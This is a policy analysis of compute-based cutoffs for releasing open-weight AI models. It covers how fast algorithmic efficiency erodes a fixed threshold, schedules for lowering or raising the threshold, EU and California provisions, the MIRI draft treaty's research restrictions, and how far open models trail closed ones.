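Restricting large training runs could also slow the search for better methods, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett, catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett added up the compute for the experiments in the original paper and noted the chips the researchers had.

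A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have blocked about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer used only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. Nine of the innovations needed almost no training compute, mostly because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

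Higher limits, closer to the cutoffs in current laws, would have blocked even fewer innovations. In Barnett's catalogue, seven used more than 10²³ FLOP, and none used more than 10²⁴. These totals often cover many separate experiments, so a limit on each training run would have blocked fewer still.

Barnett's figures cover only pre-training, and they leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and methods that closed laboratories kept secret. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required grew by about 2.5× a year. If that continues, the median requirement will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and a cap at that level would have much more effect than in the past. However, researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully and concentrate on methods that suit small models.

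Gundlach and colleagues are more inclined to think that a cap would slow research. A method that works much better at scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers could overlook it. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, describes the opposite problem of ideas that look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. A developer who only wants the best model below 10²⁴ FLOP can avoid both problems by testing at 10²⁴ FLOP. But the developer would still miss methods that researchers first discover in larger models and later adapt to smaller ones, and reasoning may have been one of these.

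Any slowdown might also take time to appear. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) includes a guess that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years after growth in compute does. Gains could therefore continue for several years after a release cutoff took effect, even if a training cap began on the same day.

### If AI systems do the research

AI systems that could do AI research might offset this slowdown by running far more experiments than people can. Some researchers expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own training methods and the resulting systems find further improvements faster.

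Epoch AI explains that the usual model of whether AI progress can sustain itself depends on a number r, defined so that doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress can accelerate on its own when r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1. Existing estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. They also mostly ignore how efficiency gains depend on the scale of compute. If past gains came largely from running known algorithms with more compute, the estimates overstate what human researchers contributed, and automating those researchers would achieve less than the model predicts.

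Better data may be easier for AI systems to find. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in datasets are the kind that automated researchers could discover by trial and error, training models on different data and keeping what works. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could complete a training run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest in Patel and Han's study, in about seven hours. The results would still have to carry over to models near the cutoff, which take at least 10,000 times as much compute to train. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it.

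A cap on the size of training runs might direct more research toward small models. Unless the cap also limited how many chips a company could use, the company could replace one training run of 10²⁷ FLOP with a thousand runs of 10²⁴. Automated researchers would then have a lot of computing power for improving models of the size that the cutoff allows. This is a serious reason not to assume that progress will stay as slow as Patel and Han found it was from 2019 to 2025, when people did nearly all the research.

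Anson Ho thinks compute bottlenecks will probably prevent explosive efficiency gains, but he still gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold gain in one year if AI systems take over the research. After such a gain, a cutoff of 10²⁴ FLOP would admit models that would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train with today's methods. Ho does not assume a cap on training, and a cap might lower the odds.

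## How long does a fixed cutoff hold, and can it be lowered on a schedule?

At the central estimate of a 10-fold efficiency gain a year, a cutoff of 10²⁴ FLOP keeps a model as capable as GPT-4 out of the open tier for about 16 months. At a 2-fold gain a year, it does so for a little over four years. A regulator can keep such models out for longer by lowering the cutoff on a schedule, but has to guess the rate of efficiency gains in advance. Lowering the cutoff 10-fold a year would also reduce it within three years to an amount of compute that one chip can supply in a month.

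### Holding time

Let C be the training compute a capability took when a model first reached it, T the cutoff, and g the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. After t years the capability takes C ÷ gᵗ. It enters the open tier when that figure has fallen to T, which gives the holding time:

t = ln(C ÷ T) ÷ ln(g)

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 20 times a cutoff of 10²⁴. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, a model as capable as GPT-4 can be trained within that cutoff after 1.3 years (ln 20 / ln 10 = 3.0 / 2.3). The table gives this time for each cutoff, at rates from the range of estimates above.

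| Cutoff | 2× a year | 3× | 6× | 10× | 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.6 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Each tenfold reduction in the initial cutoff makes it last one year longer if efficiency improves 10× a year, or 2.1 years longer if it improves 3× a year. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a safety buffer of about that size in case people find better ways to improve models after pre-training. The buffer could cover either those improvements or a year or two of efficiency gains, but not both.

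Capabilities that appear later take longer to fall below a fixed cutoff, because frontier training runs keep growing. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, a capability that first takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would come under a cutoff of 10²⁴ FLOP after 2.7 years.

The formula assumes that g is constant over time and the same at every scale, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt. If g were the 1.57× a year that Patel and Han measured for public pre-training methods at small scale, models trained below a cutoff of 10²⁴ would not reach GPT-4's level for more than six years. The formula also assumes that some developer trains and publishes a model just below the cutoff as soon as the methods allow.

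### The record since GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba published in April 2025, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train and clearly beat GPT-4 on graduate-level science questions and in LMArena's votes. A cutoff of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore have held for at most 25 months, which implies an efficiency gain of at least 4.2× a year.

A less prominent model may have matched GPT-4 with less than 10²⁴ FLOP earlier. Google's Gemma 2 27B roughly tied with GPT-4 on both measures in June 2024, but it falls below 10²⁴ FLOP only if Google trained it on fewer than about 6 trillion tokens. Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3, so Gemma probably used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency improved 3× a year, the first match below 10²⁴ FLOP would have come in December 2025, which is too late. At 60× a year, it would have come in December 2023, which looks too early, since Gemma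 only tied with GPT-4 six months later and probably used more compute. Rates of 6× and 10× give dates of November and July 2024, and the record is compatible with both.

This comparison covers one capability level on two tests, and Qwen3-30B-A3B probably knows fewer obscure facts than GPT-4 does. Some of the fall may also reflect waste in GPT-4's training, as with Grok 3 in Scher's data, but the cause doesn't matter to a regulator who based the cutoff on GPT-4.

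A cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP lasted about a year. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter article from spring 2024, reports that Cohere had by then published an open model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth of its parameters, though it doesn't name the test. An eighteenth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 100 billion, and a model of that size stays under 10²⁵ FLOP unless its developer trains it on more than 17 trillion tokens. Gemma 2 27B is a safer example, because even training it on 36 trillion tokens, as many as Qwen3-8B had, would have taken only 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

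This cutoff held longer than the four to eight months the formula predicted at rates of 3× to 10×. When a capability needs only twice the compute that the cutoff allows, better methods close the gap quickly, and the delay depends more on how long other developers take to gather data, train and publish. Holding times of less than a year in the table are therefore probably too short.

The strongest open models of 2025 used well under 10²⁵ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ and gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10²⁴. The gpt-oss-120b figure is somewhat higher than the 3 × 10²⁴ estimated from OpenAI's chip-hours. Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.8 × 10²⁵, roughly ten times as much as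 R1, according to an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR reported in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

Few reliable training compute totals are public for the leading open models of 2026. By the training compute formula, a model trained on 36 trillion tokens crosses the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only if it uses more than 46 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek V4 Pro's total of 1.6 trillion parameters is therefore not enough to determine whether it crosses the threshold.

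### A cutoff that falls every year

To keep the open tier at one level of capability, the cutoff has to fall as fast as the compute needed to reach that level:

T(t) = T₀ ÷ gᵗ

The cutoff starts at T₀ and halves every ln(2) ÷ ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year. The halving time is 12 months at 2× a year, 7.6 months at 3×, 4.6 months at 6×, 3.6 months at 10× and 2 months at 60×.

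Few regulators could change a legal limit every few months. If the cutoff is lowered once a year and algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, a cutoff that is right on the first day of the year will be ten times too high by the last. The regulator could instead start each year with the cutoff that will be right at the end of it. That would block models of the intended capability all year, but for most of the year it would also block weaker ones.

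An error in the rate compounds each year. If a regulator lowers the cutoff by 3× a year and the true rate is 10×, the cutoff is 3.3 times too high after one year, 11 times after two and 37 times after three. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, a 37-fold difference in compute corresponds to about 0.6 points, well over half the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If the regulator instead lowers the cutoff by 10× a year and the true rate is 3×, the cutoff is 37 times too low after three years. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2× to 50× a year, so a schedule of 10× a year could leave the cutoff 125 times too high or too low after three years.

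Regulators could correct the schedule using observed efficiency gains. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, proposes adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. Tests would be used to calibrate the threshold, but compute would remain the legal trigger because tests can't cover every risk. The paper leaves the details to further research. This could work well enough for a treaty that limits training. With open release, the model that shows the threshold is too high may already be public, so the regulator would need a safety margin or would have to test models before publication. The regulator would also need accurate compute figures for models below the cutoff, whose developers have the least reason to report them.

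Alternatively, the regulator could account for efficiency by picking a set of standard methods and stating the cutoff as compute spent with those methods. If the cutoff is 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer whose methods are five times as efficient reaches it at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. This treats efficient and wasteful developers more fairly than lowering a single FLOP cutoff over time. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency between models from the same developer, so a plain FLOP cutoff low enough to cover the most efficient models will also block many that are much weaker.

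But the regulator would have to measure each developer's efficiency, which amounts to measuring effective compute. Heim and Koessler list the difficulties. Researchers don't agree on which measure of performance to use, or on whether to apply it before or after post-training. Loss is easy to measure but is a poor guide to useful skills, and developers can game tests of those skills. Outside checks could also expose a company's methods to its rivals. The standard methods would go out of date as better ones spread, and every added rule makes enforcement harder. This is probably more complicated than necessary for a reporting threshold that only has to catch the strongest models of the day.

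A falling cutoff may also speed up the efficiency gains it is meant to track. Hyperdimensional compares compute thresholds with American banking rules that become stricter as a bank's capital grows. Banks generally want to grow anyway, whereas compute is a cost that AI developers already want to cut, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. A developer who wants to publish has to fit the best possible model under the limit, and a lower limit makes efficiency more valuable. How much this would raise g is unknown.

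### How low the cutoff would go

A cutoff that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP reaches 10²¹ after three years if it falls 10× a year, 6.3 years if it falls 3× a year, and ten years if it falls 2× a year. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40% of that speed, one chip completes 10²¹ operations in about 29 days. If the cutoff fell another 10× over the next year, the same chip would reach it in about three days.

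Problems would start well before then. On the 10× schedule, the cutoff drops below GPT-3's training compute after six months. A university group that repeated OpenAI's 2020 training run could not publish the model, though it would be weak by current standards. After a year the cutoff reaches the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, and further cuts start to affect the academic groups and research non-profits that train smaller models.

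Enforcement also becomes harder. The published files don't show how many tokens went into training, and if the model was trained on one privately owned chip, there are no cloud provider records to check.

Barnett writes that regulation through compute would probably fail altogether once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, meaning one that can cause a catastrophe itself, help build a model that can, or become either after modification. The holding-time formula gives a rough estimate of how long that would take. One H100, a more powerful chip than a gaming card, performs about 1.2 × 10²² operations in a year at 40% of its peak. A capability that first takes 10²⁶ FLOP would be trainable with that much compute after about four years if algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, and after about eight years at 3×. These estimates extrapolate the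 trend across four orders of magnitude of compute, and if some methods help only large runs, the true times are longer.

### Reasons to lower it more slowly, or raise it

A schedule based on g keeps capability constant, which may not be what a regulator wants. Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast to lower a cutoff, and they also give reasons for raising it.

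Regulators set the current thresholds as a precaution, under great uncertainty. If models just above a threshold turn out to do little harm, regulators should raise it so that oversight concentrates on riskier models. For open release, they can gather some of this evidence in advance, because larger closed models are already in use. They can watch what people do with a capability behind a company's safeguards before deciding whether to allow its open release. The evidence would be incomplete, since open models reach users whom a company would refuse.

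Better algorithms also subject more developers to a threshold's duties. As the same amount of compute yields more capability, more start-ups and academics have reason to train models above the threshold, and the regulator has more developers to supervise. Efficiency is therefore a reason to lower the threshold to control risk, but also a reason to raise it to control costs. Cheaper chips strengthen only the case for raising it. Heim and Koessler say that a regulator who raises a threshold to control costs accepts more risk to society.

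They think officials should consider whether to change a threshold at least every couple of months. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, it improves about 1.5× in two months, so a cutoff revised that often would stay close to its intended level, provided officials could measure the rate that quickly.

### Who can change the figure

The EU and California have both provided for updates to their thresholds, but with a different aim from holding capability constant.

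Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, which lets it change parts of a law without reopening the whole. The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Heim and Koessler find the reference to hardware confusing, because better chips don't change the risk from a model trained with a given number of operations. They also criticise the article for omitting two other reasons, better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in how well society copes with them.

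The Commission has been slow to use this power. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note seen by the news service MLex listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The threshold was still unchanged in late July.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of "frontier model" so that it applies to models at the frontier of AI development, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the same duty for "large frontier developer", which currently means a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million. The entry in the state's register of official reports, *Report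 Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no report filed yet.

The department can only recommend changes. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the legislature must now adopt any change itself. A yearly report followed by a new bill could easily take more than a year, during which the compute needed for a given capability would fall tenfold at the central estimate.

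President Biden's executive order, while it lasted, told the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly.

The EU and California instruct their regulators to keep thresholds in line with the most advanced models, which would normally mean raising them as training runs grow. These thresholds stay the same until someone acts to change them. A legislature that wanted a release cutoff to fall over time would have to give its regulator a different instruction. It could also write the dates and figures into the law, so that the cutoff fell automatically unless someone acted to stop it.

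According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed international agreements, their thresholds tend to start lower than those in national laws and are expected to be revised regularly. The MIRI draft has the fastest procedure, under which the head of its technical body could change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the agreement's executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approved it. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, the compute needed for a capability falls by less than a fifth in 30 days. However, either country could veto the threshold change.

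### Restricting research on efficiency

Another way to make a cutoff last is to slow algorithmic gains. The MIRI draft does this as part of a halt on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Runs below 10²² would need no permission. Scher and colleagues set the ban slightly below the scale of strong 2025 models, partly as a buffer against better algorithms. Inspectors would also test models from the monitored band to show the technical body how quickly smaller runs were improving.

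Without limits on research, the approval-free tier would eventually become as capable as the banned one is now. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, as the draft assumes, the holding-time formula gives 4.2 years until runs of 10²² FLOP match today's runs of 10²⁴. At the 20× that Aaron Scher separately forecast for a single year, it would take a year and a half.

Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research that would greatly increase the capability of general-purpose models or sharply reduce the compute they need. It also covers research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading training across many sites. Some of this work would continue under monitoring, and the rest would be illegal to conduct, fund, teach or publish. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques from an approved list. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would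 remain unrestricted.

Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. They still defend them in this case because steady progress would eventually make home computers dangerous, and monitoring everyone's computer would be wrong even if it were possible. Sudden advances worry them more, since a regulator can prepare for a steady trend. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at 3× a year. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that no threshold would matter.

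Barnett, also a co-author of the draft, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Closing Window*. He thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. He rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can withdraw a method that researchers already know.

Hardware limits alone can't do this. In the catalogue of 36 innovations described above, a limit of eight H100 chips would have blocked only about half, and the MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* adds that doubling or halving such a cap would change the result little, because the innovations vary so widely in how much compute they needed. The MIRI draft relies instead on interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, whistleblowers,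 and auditors inside high-risk organisations. Its drafters think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

One objection to the restrictions is that the boundary between general and applied research would be hard to draw. The draft counts selecting and generating training data among the methods used to create frontier models, and Patel and Han found that better data contributed more than better training recipes. If a hospital develops a better way to clean medical text, the same technique could improve general-purpose models. Officials would have to decide case by case, and cautious ones might stop a lot of useful work.

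Enforcement could fail too. Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse monitoring, and that governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified laboratories. If AI systems learn to do the research, restrictions aimed at people will achieve much less. Restrictions also face a legal problem in the United States. The closest precedent is a 1946 law that made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. The Supreme Court might have decided whether that violates freedom of speech in a 1979 case over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case first.

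Even imperfect restrictions would make a cutoff of any size hold about twice as long if they reduced the efficiency gain from 10× a year to 3×. Whether that delay justifies the drawbacks depends on the cutoff's purpose. Scher and colleagues want to prevent human extinction and accept large drawbacks. A government that only wanted to keep strong models from open release would struggle to justify banning research that also makes AI cheaper to train and run for everyone, including the companies whose closed models it permits.

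### Models that are already public

A lower cutoff affects only new releases. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They accept that nobody can stop people from using the ones with open weights, and their draft instead limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, so most fine-tuning of a 10²⁵ FLOP model would fall below that limit. Users can also get better results from a model without any training, for example by having it answer several times and keeping the best answer.

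Barnett adds that even if a developer deleted every copy of a dangerous model, it might not be able to prove this to another government. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can then run on a handful.

If a cutoff stays at 10²⁴ FLOP for three years while efficiency rises 10× a year, the public will have models with an effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP, the amount needed to match them with first-year methods. Cutting the limit to 10²¹ then would return new releases to the original level, a thousand times below the effective compute of models people already had. The cut would mostly prevent the publication of models weaker than those in circulation. To stop open models from improving further, the regulator would only need to start lowering the cutoff from 10²⁴ in step with efficiency gains. Going below that schedule would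 make sense mainly for specialised models, which can be dangerous in one field while being weaker overall.

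## Should the cutoff rise with the frontier instead?

The cutoff should rise if the danger from an open model depends on how far it trails the best closed ones, but not if some fixed level of capability is enough to do the harm. Under a fixed compute cutoff, open models keep improving but probably fall further behind the frontier each year. The rule therefore gets looser if measured by absolute capability, but probably stricter if measured by the gap.

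### The case for watching the gap

One argument for raising the cutoff with the frontier is that the harm an open model can do depends on how long defenders have had a better one. Suppose a new closed model can find security flaws in widely used software, and the company that trained it lets software makers use it first. By the time an open model can do the same, they may have fixed most of the flaws it would find. The open model would then do little harm, even though it is stronger than anything the regulator had in mind when setting the cutoff.

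Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give an economic basis for this view. They ask who benefits as training gets cheaper, whether through better algorithms or cheaper chips. Training a model to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Their model has two steps:

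performance = f_a(f_h(dollars))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, so more developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues took both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to training data.

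Large investors benefit from the performance effect too. The biggest spenders therefore get new capabilities first, followed by mid-sized companies and eventually individuals. By then, the biggest spenders have more advanced ones. They also widen their lead by raising their budgets and keeping their best methods secret. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of a few large developers, who could use their lead to build defences.

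That defence has limits. The lead shrinks once further gains in performance have little practical value. Attack may be easier than defence in some fields, and defensive systems may need legal permission to act inside sensitive networks or monitor private messages. Pilz and colleagues also want developers to give the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers, because publishing them spreads a capability at once and ends the period in which defenders can prepare.

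Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls that period an "adaptation buffer". It starts when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she proposes using the time to prepare infrastructure operators for new kinds of attack, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also take the general approach of reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

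Toner thinks that trying to stop the spread indefinitely would fail and would require more and more surveillance. She compares it to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. But she supports delaying open releases by months or years to lengthen the buffer. A release cutoff can provide such a delay even if it can't keep a capability private forever.

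### Improving while falling behind

A short calculation shows how a fixed cutoff can look too loose and too strict at once. Suppose the compute of the largest training run grows 5× a year, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year for everyone. The effective compute of the best permitted model then grows by g each year, and the frontier's grows by 5 × g. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as in the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted, the open tier advances at this fraction of the frontier's pace:

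relative pace = ln g ÷ (ln g + ln 5)

| Efficiency gain a year | Open tier's pace relative to the frontier | Growth in its effective compute over three years | Lag added each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 41% | 27-fold | 7 months |
| 6× | 53% | 216-fold | 6 months |
| 10× | 59% | 1,000-fold | 5 months |

If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, the frontier's effective compute grows 125,000-fold over the same three years, and the open tier falls about 15 months further behind.

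The result is not very sensitive to the growth of frontier compute. If it grows 4× a year instead of 5×, the open tier advances at 62% of the frontier's pace with a 10× efficiency gain. If frontier compute stopped growing, the gap would stop widening.

The assumption that everyone gets the same efficiency gain matters more. Methods that work best at large scale, or that leading companies keep secret, would slow the open tier further, while distillation would speed it up. To narrow the gap, the tier's yearly efficiency gain would have to be more than five times the frontier's. If the frontier gains 3× a year, the tier needs more than 15×, which is close to Scher's median estimate of 16× for catch-up progress. A fixed tier could therefore narrow the gap for a while, but probably not for long, because the gains from distillation shrink as it catches up.

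The calculation also leaves out inference compute, and it assumes that a given gap in effective compute always means the same gap in capability.

Two DeepSeek models allow a rough check of the table's prediction. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, R1 has 142.2 points and V3.2 has 146.5. Over the same months, the top closed score rose from 147.3, for OpenAI's o3, to 153.5, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. With almost constant compute, DeepSeek gained about 4.3 points while the closed frontier gained 6.2, so the gap grew from 5 points to 7. DeepSeek improved at 69% of the frontier's pace, somewhat faster than the table predicts. But each score is uncertain by several points, so the comparison is more useful as an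 illustration of the pattern than as a measurement of the rate.

### How far behind open models are

Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the same index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier figures, from October 2025, were three months and 7 points.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.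 AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

A short lag can still leave a large difference in ability when the frontier has just jumped. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for hacking at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open model, on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2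 but was far behind the American leaders. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on Epoch's hacking index at six to seven months.

These figures don't measure the lag that a fixed release cutoff would produce. They compare the frontier with open models of any size, whose developers can use more compute whenever they can afford it. A fixed cutoff would limit how much compute those developers could use.

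Most of the leading open models with recent compute estimates from Epoch AI took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a cutoff of 10²⁴ would have blocked them. If efficiency improves 10× a year, limiting developers to a fifth of the compute puts them about five months further behind. A four-month lag would become about nine months, and would then grow every year the cutoff stayed fixed.

### A cutoff tied to the largest training run

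If the gap is what matters, a fixed cutoff becomes stricter than necessary as the frontier advances, and the obvious correction is to raise it. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, has argued for dynamic thresholds because any single number quickly goes out of date. But she warns that compute is only weakly connected to risk, and that moving a compute threshold does not change this. She would use an index that also includes tests for the particular risks a government cares about, and update it over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which California's governor commissioned, similarly recommends that policymakers be able to replace a metric as well as update its value.

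Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, describe a moving compute threshold. Every three months, a regulator would record the largest training run so far, and the rule would cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of that compute. They forecast how many models this rule would cover and how many would exceed the fixed thresholds in current laws. For both forecasts, they project the total compute available for AI, assign 30–40% of it to training models for release, and divide that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

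The median forecast is that a total of 165 models will have exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. The differences between yearly medians imply about 22 new models above the threshold in 2025 and 48 in 2028. A threshold that rises with the frontier would cover 14 to 16 new models a year throughout this period, with most of the uncertainty between 6 and 35.

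A fixed release cutoff at 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore rule out open release for more than twice as many new models in 2028 as in 2025, although many of their developers would have kept them closed anyway. The forecast may be too low because it relies on a database of notable models that misses many smaller ones. The forecast's intervals contained the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning used those years to build the forecast.

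For someone who wants defenders to have time, a stable number of covered models matters less than a stable delay. Suppose the cutoff always equals the compute of the largest run divided by R. A capability that first appears in the largest run then reaches the open tier after:

delay in years = ln R ÷ (ln g + ln 5)

With R at 10, the delay is about seven months if efficiency improves 10× a year and ten months if it improves 3×. The delay stays the same for every later capability, provided the growth rates hold. Under a fixed cutoff, the delay gets longer as the frontier moves further from the cutoff, as the holding times in the previous section showed.

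A regulator can also choose the delay first and calculate the cutoff from it. If efficiency improves 10× a year, a one-year delay requires R to be 50, and a two-year delay requires 2,500. If the largest run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the cutoffs are 10²⁵ FLOP for one year and 2 × 10²³ FLOP for two. At 3× a year, R would only need to be 15 for one year and 225 for two. The regulator still has to guess the rate of efficiency gains, as with a schedule for lowering the cutoff, but an error changes the length of the delay without compounding every year.

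A rising cutoff keeps the delay stable but lets the open tier advance at the frontier's full pace. If efficiency improves 10× a year, the tier's effective compute grows 50-fold each year, compared with 10-fold under a fixed cutoff. Anyone who accepted the original tier because of the absolute capability it allowed therefore has more reason to object to a rising cutoff than to a fixed one.

A cutoff based on the largest run also depends on a single figure that companies rarely publish, and one inefficient run can distort it. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, released in August. If those estimates are right, a cutoff at a tenth of the largest run would have been 5 × 10²⁵ when GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 scored 150.0 points to Grok 4's 147.4, yet its training compute was only about a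 third above the cutoff for open release. A company could also raise the cutoff for everyone by training a very large model badly. Basing the cutoff on the typical compute of several leading models, or on their measured capability, would make this harder.

### Comparing each release with the last

A US export rule of January 2025, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, used the best open model as its reference point. It controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, one of the thresholds that Kumar and Manning examine. It exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open one. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule, reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model when they could download a better one for free. It also judged that the benefits of publishing open models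 outweighed the risks at the time. In May 2025 the bureau began rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

The exemption for weaker closed models made sense for export controls, because restricting such a model would keep little from an adversary. But every stronger open release would have widened the exemption, and the rule did not limit open releases.

A regulator could apply the same comparison to open release and allow a developer to publish any model that adds little risk beyond that of models people can already download. Blocking such a model would deprive users of its benefits and barely hinder attackers. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If every new model may be slightly more dangerous than the last, a long enough series can reach any level of danger without any release failing the test.

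Epoch AI's index shows how this could happen. The table lists five open models, each scoring higher than the one before, with confidence intervals.

| Open model | Released | Score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated version | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
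| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

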